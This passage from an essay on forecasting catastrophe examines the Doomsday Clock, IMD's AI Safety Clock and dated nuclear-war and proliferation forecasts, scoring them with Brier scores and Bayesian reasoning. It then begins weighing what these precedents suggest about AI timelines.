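| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change considered for the first time |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | US–Russian arms talks; Copenhagen climate agreement |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers; "failure of leadership" |

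### Why nobody can score it

The Clock's settings can't be scored as forecasts because they don't specify an event, a date or a probability. If a nuclear war had broken out in 1992, when the Clock was at 17 minutes to midnight, the Bulletin could have said that it had never promised safety. Nor would the 2026 setting of 85 seconds be proved wrong if no war ever came.

The Bulletin does not present the Clock as a forecast. Transcend Media Service's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015) reprints answers to common questions by Kennette Benedict, who had just retired as the Bulletin's executive director. She wrote that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and compared the board to a doctor who looks at test results, talks to the family and reaches a diagnosis. But a doctor's diagnoses can be checked over a career against whether patients recover, while the board has only one case to assess and has never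 said what would show that it had judged wrongly.

The Clock's subject has also changed. Until 2007, midnight meant nuclear war. The board then added climate change and developments in the life sciences and other new technologies, and its more recent statements also cover disinformation and AI. Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons analyst, complained that this made it "impossible to make comparisons" with settings before 2007, as The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* reports. The same article points out that a nuclear war would presumably have a definable start, while climate change gets worse by degrees, so it's unclear how anyone would recognise a climate midnight. A single hand also can't show two dangers moving in opposite directions. If the risk of war fell while the climate got worse, the board could leave the time unchanged.

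The board now considers AI when setting the Clock, but its concerns about AI in 2026 were mostly different from Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. *Disruptive technologies* (2026) discusses AI-designed pathogens, deepfakes and the use of opaque systems in nuclear command. It does not discuss when AI might match people at most mental work, so the Clock is no guide to AI timelines.

The Clock's setting also failed to reflect the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) treats it as beyond serious dispute that this was the closest the world has come to nuclear war. On 24 October the chemist Harrison Brown began a guest editorial for the Bulletin on a flight to Washington, unsure whether anyone would live to print it. "Midnight is upon us," he wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *Doomsday Clock Panel To Set Risk of Global Catastrophe*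 from a Guardian report. But the hand still stood at seven minutes when the editorial appeared, according to Wargowski's *Deja vu and nuclear roulette* (2022). Rabinowitch next moved it a year later, to 12 minutes. Someone who looked only at the settings would think the early 1960s were a time of steadily growing safety.

Benedict explained that too little was known during the crisis to justify a change. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020), though critical of the Clock, agrees that blaming the Bulletin would be unfair. The crisis was over within days, and nobody outside the Soviet navy knew that an officer named Vasili Arkhipov had argued against starting a war. Rabinowitch later said he wanted the Clock to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of international politics. That's a reasonable aim for a magazine cover, but nuclear war would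 quite possibly begin in a crisis lasting days, so a Clock that ignores such crises leaves out a large part of the risk.

The Clock can be slow to respond even to a long crisis. Bronson said the board chose not to move the hand when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because it had already allowed for the rising tension. Eleven months later, the board moved the hand ten seconds and gave the war as the main reason.

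### Arsenals, treaties and other yardsticks

The Clock might still be useful as a signal if its keepers set it closer to midnight in more dangerous years. This is a much weaker requirement than forecasting accurately, and we can at least compare the settings with a few other measures of danger.

The clock's settings match the number of nuclear weapons badly. The history blog Airminded's *Five to* (2007) notes that the hand was at two or three minutes to midnight for most of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had very few long-range warheads. It was much further from midnight in the 1960s, when a full-scale war between two nuclear powers first became possible. Between 1995 and 2007, the number of nuclear weapons fell by about a third, from more than 40,000 to roughly 26,000, but the board moved the hand from 14 minutes to five. Will Boisvert of The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think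 tank that dislikes apocalyptic arguments, similarly points out that the hand is nearer midnight than it was in 1962, although there are now far fewer warheads than at the peak.

This isn't decisive, because the size of an arsenal is a better guide to how bad a war would be than to how likely it is. Two nervous governments with a hundred bombs each could be more dangerous than two calm ones with ten thousand.

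Treaties fit the Clock's moves much better. Five of the eight moves away from midnight followed a major arms agreement (in 1963, 1969, 1972, 1988 and 1991), and a sixth, in 2010, came while the United States and Russia were negotiating one. Bronson also said that arms control agreements and changes in military posture tend to move the hand back. But a treaty can reassure people without removing many weapons. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, and both sides went on to fit their missiles with several warheads each. Warrior Maven's *Doomsday how accurate is the atomic clock*, a hostile opinion piece, criticizes the Bulletin for rewarding the treaties of 1963 and 1972 while Soviet warheads multiplied. So the settings seem to follow diplomacy more closely than weapons, but they can't show which is the better guide to the chance of war.

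Experts' estimates of the probability of nuclear war would be the natural comparison for the Clock's settings, but hardly anyone collected them regularly during the Cold War, so no long series exists.

Economists and others have used the Clock in statistical studies, though none of these tests whether the settings were right. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, asked whether Americans save less when they fear a war, since people who doubt they have a future should spend more now. He built four measures of perceived threat, all from the Clock, added them to a standard model of saving, and found a large and statistically significant effect each time. He did not consider the tests conclusive. By then the Bulletin had moved the hand only ten times, so something else that changed over the same decades could easily have produced the result. Even if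 the effect is real, it shows that the Clock reflected public fear, which may or may not have been well founded.

Two later comparisons are weaker still. A CXO Advisory analysis found practically no relationship between the Clock and returns on American shares, according to InvestorPlace's *What Is the Doomsday Clock?*. Researchers at the hospital group Mass General Brigham related the Clock's settings to mental and physical health, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Surprising link between doomsday clock, mental and physical health*. But the hand has moved almost entirely toward midnight since 1991, so it will correlate with anything else that has steadily worsened since then, whatever the cause.

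### A scale that stops at midnight

Up to and including 1991 the Bulletin moved the hand seven times in each direction. Since then it has moved it 12 times toward midnight and once away. Between 1991 and 2007 the hand went from 17 minutes to five, or 12 minutes in 16 years. At that pace it would have arrived at midnight after another

5 ÷ (12 ÷ 16) ≈ 6.7 years,

in 2013. The board obviously couldn't announce the end of the world in 2013, so it had to take smaller steps if it wanted to go on warning that things were getting worse. It moved the hand by 30 seconds in 2017 and again in 2018, then by 20, ten, one and four. UnHerd returned to the subject in 2024 and mocked the Bulletin for slicing the remaining time into "finer and finer fragments."

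Moves of the Clock don't have a consistent meaning across decades. The four-minute move in 1949 removed more than half of the time remaining, while the four-second move in 2026 removed less than a twentieth. The 1949 move was therefore 60 times as large in absolute time and about 13 times as large as a share of the time remaining. The board has never said which comparison it intends, and neither is a sensible measure of how much worse the first Soviet bomb was than the events of 2025. In 2025 the board told readers to take even a single second as a sign of "extreme danger." One second is a tenth of a degree on a clock face, which is too little to see, so readers have to rely on the written statement to understand the warning.

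The scale was once too short at the end farthest from midnight as well. The original drawing showed only part of the clock face, so when the directors set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, they had to put the hand outside the part shown.

The board's reasoning pushes it to sound more alarmed every year, although it has often left the hand alone, as it did at 100 seconds in January 2021 and January 2022. In its 2025 statement, the board warned that every second of delay made disaster more likely. A year later, in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), it complained that the major powers had ignored the warning and become more aggressive. If delay increases the danger, a year of inaction by leaders is enough reason to move the hand. Small errors can also add up, because the board compares each year mainly with the ones just before it. If it slightly overstates how much worse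 things have become each time, the hand will drift toward midnight even when the danger isn't growing.

The board did make one long-range comparison, in 2020, when it wrote that the world was more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War." This is hard to reconcile with the Bulletin's own view of October 1962, unless the board was also counting climate change and disinformation, in which case it was comparing different sets of risks.

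How much should someone learn from an announcement, then? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board moves the hand forward in 90% of the years when danger has risen and in 60% of the years when it hasn't. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after a forward move, put the chance that danger has risen at

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

That is barely more than the reader already believed. If the same board doesn't move the hand forward, the chance drops to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. Reassurance from people inclined to warn is more informative than another warning. By this argument, the most informative setting may well be the one in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (2023), a reprint of the December 1991 editorial that moved the hand from ten minutes to 17. Its editors told readers that much of the nuclear danger had gone, even though they made their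 living from that danger.

### The critics and the Bulletin's defence

Most critics accuse the Bulletin of presenting political opinions as measurements. *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says the Clock has gone from a scientific instrument to "more of an advocacy tool" and blames an "overwhelmingly liberal" reading of events. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* argues that reporters treat the Clock as a science-based metaphor, but that the board is offering political judgements. It asks readers to imagine how the press would treat the Clock if it came from a Bulletin of the Political Scientists. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* says the board routinely casts the United States as the main source of instability.

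The case that the Clock is simply partisan is weak. Six of its eight moves away from midnight, including the largest, came under Republican presidents. The 2026 statement also listed Russia and China before the United States among the countries that had become more aggressive. But it criticised only the United States' domestic politics at length, and one of its four recommendations was for Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy." Many scientists would agree with that, but getting from any measurement of global danger to that recommendation takes a good deal of political judgement.

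Other critics say the Clock's warning is too vague. Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, doubts that cyberattacks belong in the same category as nuclear war, and thinks that putting so many problems in "one apocalypse-basket" muddles the message. A government that wanted to act on the Clock would have to read the accompanying statement to find out which danger had grown, and would then have no need for the Clock itself.

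Benedict answered that the Clock is a metaphor, "a reminder of the perils we must address," and that wanting the species to survive is not a political agenda. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the Bulletin insists it wants to spur action, not spread fear. The statements do include specific requests. In *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), for example, the board asked the United States and Russia to keep to the central limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range weapons, and to exchange data.

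This defence seems fine for a magazine cover, which can warn readers without measuring the risk. It works less well for a board that counts in seconds and announces records, since "the closest it has ever been" means something only if the settings are on one scale. Benedict also claimed that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight "almost as often" as toward it. As of 2015, it had moved the hand away eight times and toward midnight 13 times, and all six moves since have been toward midnight.

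She also answered people who pointed out that the world had survived 68 years of warnings, writing that disaster had not come because national leaders had so far heeded them. This defence treats the warnings as self-defeating forecasts, which help prevent what they predict. Public pressure did sometimes matter. For instance, the Bulletin credits protests in Western Europe with inspiring the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But that is evidence for the effect of protest in general rather than of the Clock, whose hand did not move during the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War.

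### The AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 the Swiss business school IMD launched an AI Safety Clock, directly imitating the Doomsday Clock. Midnight stands for "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence," by which IMD means autonomous AI that operates outside human control and could do humanity significant harm. This end point is narrower than the Bulletin's, but people could still disagree about whether the world had reached it.

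IMD's method is also a little more explicit. Its staff track how sophisticated AI systems are, how autonomously they work and how far they can act in the world. They combine automatically collected data with expert opinion, so the time still depends on judgement.

A year after its launch, IMD's clock stood at 20 minutes to midnight, nine minutes closer than at the start (IMD, 2025), so it must have started at 29. The last four of those nine minutes came in a single move, which IMD attributed to the spread of AI agents and the use of AI in weapons. In March 2026, IMD moved the clock to 18 minutes for similar reasons, including AI in critical infrastructure (IMD, 2026).

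IMD has never said that a minute stands for any length of time, so a date extrapolated from these numbers is not IMD's forecast. At the first year's pace of nine minutes a year, the remaining 20 minutes would have run out in about 2.2 years, at the end of 2027. At the pace of the next six months, when the clock moved two minutes, the remaining 18 would last four and a half years, until September 2030.

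## Nuclear forecasts with dates and probabilities

Some people who feared nuclear weapons gave dates and probabilities in their forecasts, which the keepers of both clocks avoid doing. The deadlines of the best-known of these forecasts have passed.

In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist and former physicist, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that unless governments restricted nuclear arms, starting with an end to testing, the arms race would speed up and spread. In that case, he said, it was "not a risk but a certainty" that China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

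China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years. But by the end of 1970 there had been no nuclear explosion by accident or in war. The closest case was in 1966, when an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. The arms race Snow had warned about continued, so his condition still held. He could have argued that it lapsed in 1963, when governments banned tests in the atmosphere, but the superpowers kept testing underground and building missiles.

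A reporter asked President John F. Kennedy, in *The President's News Conference* (1963), whether he still hoped for a test ban. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful." He also saw a possibility that a president in the 1970s would face as many as 25. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. India became the seventh with its first test in 1974. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, fewer than the 10 Kennedy feared by 1970.

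Kennedy expressed a fear and attached a condition to it. Governments signed the partial test ban that August and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so his forecast was more plausibly self-defeating than Ehrlich's.

### Allison's bets and Lugar's experts

In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that unless Washington changed course, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead." His book *Nuclear Terrorism*, published that year, makes the same forecast if governments kept doing what they were doing. In *Nuclear attack worst case reality* he gave the end date as 2014. Allison also bet several sceptical colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen by then, and lost.

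Allison (2018), in an article also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, described the original forecast as covering an attack "somewhere in the world." That is a weaker claim than the one he had published, which was about an attack on the United States. He stood by the forecast and put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. That attack didn't happen either.

In the meantime, governments had removed all weapons-usable material from over a dozen countries and closed or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors, among other measures Allison lists. These precautions might excuse his first forecast, which assumed no new ones, but not his second, which he made after weighing them. Allison acknowledged that he felt passionate about the subject and wrote, "I may have slipped from analysis to advocacy." He added that the central point was not whether the odds were 51% or 15%.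 That may be reasonable for someone arguing for cheap precautions, but it makes his 51% hard to take as a considered estimate.

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions to 132 security experts for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) and got 85 replies, including one from Allison. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within five years and within ten. The average answer was 16.4% for five years and 29.2% for ten, and the medians were 10% and 20%. No such attack occurred within the ten years.

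People usually quote the 29.2% average, sometimes incorrectly. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) lists a paper citing the survey that gives the figure as the chance of an attack on the United States. The average depends heavily on a few respondents. Four said 100%. Another 13 chose a number from 50 to 59, while only one chose a number in the forties and one in the sixties, so most of the 13 probably wrote 50%, perhaps to mean they had no idea. If all 13 wrote 50%, these 17 people contributed 13 of the 29 percentage points.

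Lugar said that his survey was not a scientific poll. He was also an advocate, having co-written the law under which the United States paid to secure Soviet weapons. Of his respondents, 79% thought their own countries were spending too little on such work, and none thought they were spending too much.

### What one quiet decade reveals

A common way to score a probability is the **Brier score**, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The average forecast in Lugar's survey, rounded to 29%, scores

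(0.29 − 0)² ≈ 0.084,

while someone who had said 5% would have scored 0.05² = 0.0025. The experts' penalty is about 34 times as large, which makes them look hopeless.

The evidence against the experts is much weaker than that. As with the 10% and 1% forecasts of human extinction, one quiet decade does little to separate the two forecasts. The probability of a quiet decade was 0.95 under the lower forecast and 0.71 under the experts', so someone who had found them equally credible in 2005 would have moved only to about 57% to 43% in favour of the lower one. It would take 11 quiet decades in a row to raise those odds above 20 to one. If the true risk had been exactly 29%, the experts would still have had the worse score 71% of the time. Their average penalty would have been lower, at 0.21 against 0.26, but this would have shown only over many decades.

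Unlike forecasters who gave lower probabilities, Snow and the four respondents who answered 100% ruled out a decade without the event they predicted, so one such decade was enough to prove them wrong.

In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reanalysed Lugar's results and called the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because only 1% of respondents put the ten-year risk of nuclear attack at zero. But a 5% forecast can be good even if the event doesn't happen. In an illustrative calculation, they update the experts' answers on the absence of an attack, and the average falls only from 29.2% to 23.2%. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a similar mistake by suggesting that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

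Lugar's survey provides a slightly better test if we include its questions about biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Lugar thought the answers implied a combined risk of as much as 70% over ten years for all four kinds of attack, including nuclear. Booker and colleagues count no attacks of any of the four kinds. Lugar's figure implies a 30% chance of that outcome, while a sceptic who gave each kind of attack an independent 5% chance would have put it at 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%. The outcome therefore shifts the odds toward the sceptic by 2.7 to one.

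Allison defended his forecast by comparing it to a coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time, and correctly pointed out that one tail is little evidence about the coin's weighting. He also said it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to reject his estimate, which is nearly right, since it would take five in a row by the usual 5% standard. Two quiet decades have now passed. The chance of that was 0.49² ≈ 24% on his estimate, and 90% on the estimate of a sceptic who said 5% per decade. That ratio of nearly four to one is enough to make someone who had thought the two estimates equally plausible favour the sceptic's.

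### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of going 81 years without such use is (1 − yearly risk)^81. The same assumptions give the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
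|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The long peace is therefore decent evidence against a yearly risk of 3% or more. It hardly helps distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, although at 1% a nuclear war in the next century is more likely than not. People tend to underestimate how quickly small risks add up, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), so a forecast of "1% a year" may sound less alarming than the risk warrants.

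One objection to this calculation is that nobody would be making it if a severe enough nuclear war had happened. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, and it also applies to forecasts of human extinction.

How much it matters depends on how many wars would leave no one to count. Let *p* be the yearly risk of war and *k* the chance that a war leaves no observers. Someone is still around after each year with probability 1 − *pk*, so the chance that a surviving observer sees 81 quiet years is

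((1 − *p*) / (1 − *pk*))^81.

With *p* at 3%, this is 8% if every war leaves observers, 11% if one war in ten leaves none, 29% if half leave none, and 100% if all leave none. The correction is therefore small unless a large share of nuclear wars would end humanity, or at least the kind of society that keeps such records.

Some philosophers reject the objection even for wars that kill everyone. In a well-known example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't wonder about it if they had killed him, but his survival is still good evidence that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, human survival would be evidence that the risk was low.

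The dispute hardly affects these forecasts. Allison predicted the loss of a city, and Lugar asked about a single explosion. Even after a war that killed 10 million people, more than 99.8% of the world's population would be alive and able to record that the pessimistic forecasts had been correct.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than wars, so they might provide the data that the long peace doesn't. In November 1979 a training scenario running on live American warning computers looked like a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

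Turning such episodes into a yearly risk requires estimating how likely each was to end in war, and even people with excellent information disagree about this. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at about one in a hundred. At a yearly risk of 1%, those two weeks in 1962 were as dangerous as 40 to 69 years by Kennedy's estimate, or one year by Bundy's.

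Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been ten serious near misses. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a war, the chance of escaping all ten was 0.9^10 ≈ 35%, and people have been rather lucky. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of escaping all ten was about 90%, and little luck was involved. The list of incidents is the same in both cases, so people will read it as evidence of luck or of working safeguards depending on whether they already think deterrence is fragile or robust. More detailed histories can narrow the disagreement by showing how many safeguards were left when an alarm ended. For example, if Petrov had passed on the 1983 warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

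Near misses are a reason not to dismiss every failed nuclear forecast. They show that some years without nuclear war were less safe than they looked, so a forecaster who gave war a probability of a few per cent may have been right about the danger. They don't justify Snow's forecast, because he presented it as certain.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2024

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public.

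The survey may have attracted experts who were unusually worried about nuclear war. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 specialists directly and advertised through professional groups, and people who think nuclear war is a serious possibility are probably more willing to spend a working day on a survey about it. But the public was even more worried, so knowledge of nuclear weapons doesn't seem to make people pessimistic. The superforecasters have the better record in general, though most of the evidence for forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within about six months.

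These forecasts, and some of the earlier ones, are easier to compare as yearly risks. The last column shows how likely 81 years without the forecast event would have been if the same yearly risk had applied since 1945.

| Forecasters | Forecast | Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 (median) | 29% chance of use in combat within 50 years | 0.7% | 57% |
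| Lugar's experts, 2005 (median) | 20% chance of an attack within 10 years | 2.2% | 16% |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 (average) | 29.2% chance of an attack within 10 years | 3.4% | 6% |
| Experts, 2024 (median) | 5% chance of 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.25% | 82% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 (median) | 1% chance of 10 million deaths before 2045 | 0.05% | 96% |

We should expect some of the spread because the forecasts cover different events, and a single bomb is more likely than 10 million deaths. Only the forecasts from Lugar's experts seem inconsistent with the long peace, and that comparison is a little unfair. Most of these experts thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out an attack, and few people worried about nuclear terrorism for much of the period since 1945.

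The outcome by 2045 probably won't settle which group was right in 2024. If there is no catastrophe, the evidence will only slightly favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 99% chance, compared with the experts' 95%. If there is one, the evidence will favour the experts by five to one. Williams and colleagues therefore also asked about events that might change the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and the same chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then. Those answers will be easier to score, although someone can be good at predicting invasions and still be wrong about whether they lead to nuclear war.

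Excellent forecasters can also disagree widely about nuclear risk. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight of them estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the next month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to figures in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). No such attack occurred, as all eight had thought overwhelmingly likely. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, another group put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35% and the chance of a Russian nuclear test at about 7%. Neither event occurred, which is consistent with both estimates.

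### Forecasts of new nuclear states

Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons are much easier to score than forecasts of their use. Many countries could build a bomb, so there are many separate outcomes to check, and a test explosion is hard to miss. Lugar's experts expected an average of 1.8 new nuclear states within five years, 4.0 within ten and 7.5 within 20. North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, was the only one. Only three of the 63 people who answered the 20-year question expected fewer than two. If Iran, perhaps the next most likely country, had also built a bomb, the 20-year average would still have been nearly four times the actual number.

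Tetlock and colleagues scored a more careful set of forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they asked small groups of specialists and generalists how likely each of about 20 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within five, ten and 25 years. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea followed. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the specialists did so less. The team had suspected the opposite, since alarm makes the specialists' subject look important. The specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists (lower is more accurate).

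The specialists were also very good at telling which countries were likely to go nuclear. When a country that went nuclear within 25 years was randomly paired with one that didn't, the specialists had given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, and the generalists about 89%, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The samples were small, with only four specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which is crude for rare events. The 1997 group's probabilities for secessions and border changes were too low on average, so the forecasters did not exaggerate every kind of upheaval.

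Government analysts had improved at the same task decades earlier. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80% of the testable ones were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from early failures. They could learn because countries kept revealing whether they wanted the bomb, which gave analysts a kind of feedback that nobody forecasting nuclear war has had.

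The record shows that forecasters, even specialists, tended to overestimate how many countries would get nuclear weapons. On nuclear war and terrorism, it refutes Snow's certainty and is moderate evidence against Allison's 51%. But it can't show that forecasters who put the risk of nuclear war at around 1% a year were too alarmed, because 81 years without one would be unsurprising even if they were right.

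## What the three precedents predict about AI timelines

People who forecast climate change, famine and nuclear war erred in both directions, so people with opposing views about AI timelines can find support in their records. Some writers infer that warnings of disaster tend to exaggerate, which would mean that the dates forecast for AI are too early. Others infer that experts understate dangers for fear of sounding alarmist, which would make those dates too late. A few think AI differs too much from the earlier dangers for either inference to hold.

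### Warnings that overshoot

Pessimists Archive argues that because the famines Ehrlich predicted never came, history will prove Yudkowsky "just as wrong." The article also objects to Yudkowsky's comparison of fighting a superhuman AI to playing chess against a computer, arguing that chess is a bounded game which a program can practise millions of times, unlike the real world. That objection would be equally strong if Ehrlich had been right, so his failure adds little to it.

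In the CSIS article, James Lewis draws on a longer list of precedents and calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. But he also thinks nuclear weapons posed a real threat to human existence, so by his own account at least one fear of this kind was reasonable. He doesn't explain why AI belongs with overpopulation rather than nuclear weapons. He says people believe in AI doom because films about nuclear war made them fear science, because they have lost faith in democratic government, and because scary stories attract audiences. All of this could be true whether or not AI is dangerous.

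Mueller's examples of false alarms include a British prime minister's warning, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. It is an odd example because, although civilisation survived, the war that began in 1939 killed tens of millions of people.

Recht (2026) makes a better argument in *The Doom Franchise*, because it concerns method. He traces a line from *The Population Bomb* to AI forecasts through World3, the simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*. He thinks charts and simulations lend "illusory objectivity" to fears people already have, and notes that exponential curves quickly reach extreme values. Wadhams's forecast of an ice-free Arctic failed in this way. Climate modellers also used simulations, though, and their temperature projections did well. But they could build on measured physics, which AI forecasters don't have, so Recht's criticism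 is probably a better guide to AI timelines than the climate modellers' success.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the more general claim that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. In Tetlock's study of nuclear proliferation, however, generalists overestimated the danger even more than specialists did.

### The charge of crying wolf

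In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for a group that campaigns against AI harms, Jones (2026) says technologists have raised alarms for years to make their products look powerful, and that none of what they warned about has happened. But the dated predictions Jones lists promised progress rather than warned of danger. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years, and Elon Musk said about 15 years ago that someone would walk on Mars within ten. Jones also cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk as a warning that risks were imminent, but that statement gave no date.

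The first reply to the charge is that a warning can't have failed before the period it covers has ended. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade is above 10%. Nobody can check that until 2036. The second reply is that calling for a precaution is different from predicting a disaster. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Someone could sensibly have signed it while thinking that year's systems were probably safe.

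These replies excuse too much if the warnings have no deadline. Pessimists Archive borrows a good question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich: how many years must pass without the end of the world before a believer should change their mind? It then asks Yudkowsky to name a date. According to the article, he once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will start kindergarten in about 2028, but "a fair chance" is so vague that almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

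A forecaster who publishes probabilities has already answered Brand's question. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years, another gives it 10%, and a reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without AGI, the odds shift to 5 to 9 against the first forecaster, so the reader should now think there is about a 36% chance that the first is right. The first forecaster has lost some credibility but is far from refuted.

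A run of failed AI warnings would be evidence about the people who gave them, and only indirectly about AI. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the false alarms were a good reason to stop trusting the boy, but they had no effect on the number of wolves, and a wolf did eventually come.

### Experts who hold back

Yudkowsky argued in an essay that there is no fire alarm for AGI. Katja Grace (2021) takes him to mean that no future advance will make it socially acceptable to fear AGI openly. If so, people who privately expect AGI soon would say so late or never. MIRI's Soares adds that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to dismiss a worry if the speaker sounds ashamed of it.

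A summary of Grace's reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, calls this idea the "fear shame hypothesis." Grace agrees that people tend to be less cautious about a risk when others are watching. But she doubts that they need a single alarm to overcome this, because people normally gather evidence and argue about it, and a few brave ones speak up early despite some embarrassment. If she is right, experts' reluctance to voice concern should fade as evidence accumulates, and the bias would be largest early on.

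AI researchers also have a history that could have made them cautious. According to *Facing AI extinction* (2023), by a researcher with ten years in the field, several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. They worked on narrower goals such as autonomous driving and dismissed outsiders' worries as science fiction. This resembles what Brysse and colleagues thought had happened at NASA after the ozone warning of 1992, except that the AI researchers were embarrassed by failed promises rather than a warning. The account is one person's impression, but it could explain why experts' forecasts might be too late even if nobody punished them for sounding alarmed.

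Campaigners' favourite example of forecasts that were too late is powered flight. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites Wilbur Wright, who once despaired that it would take a thousand years. Two years later the *New York Times* said it would take a million, and the Wright brothers flew about two months after that. Wright's forecast was too late even though he was as close to the technology as anyone alive, while Musk, who was also close to his technology, predicted a landing on Mars too early. Wright's discouragement and Musk's salesmanship probably affected their forecasts more than their knowledge did.

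Even if experts do hold back, the published dates aren't necessarily too late. Experts who fear embarrassment may publish no date at all, which leaves the public record to less cautious people. The average published date could then be too early.

### The reference-class objection

Arguments from bias are easy to reverse. *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) gives the example of settling the moon, where science fiction and defence contractors might bias people toward the idea and dislike of technology might bias them against it. With AI, a critic can say that safety researchers want their work to matter, and a defender can say that other AI researchers don't want to think theirs is dangerous. The essay accepts such arguments when they provide surprising information, when someone has measured the bias, or when there is a less biased source to use instead. Everyone already knows that AI safety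 researchers are worried about AI, so pointing it out doesn't meet the first condition. Past forecasts of the right kind could meet the second.

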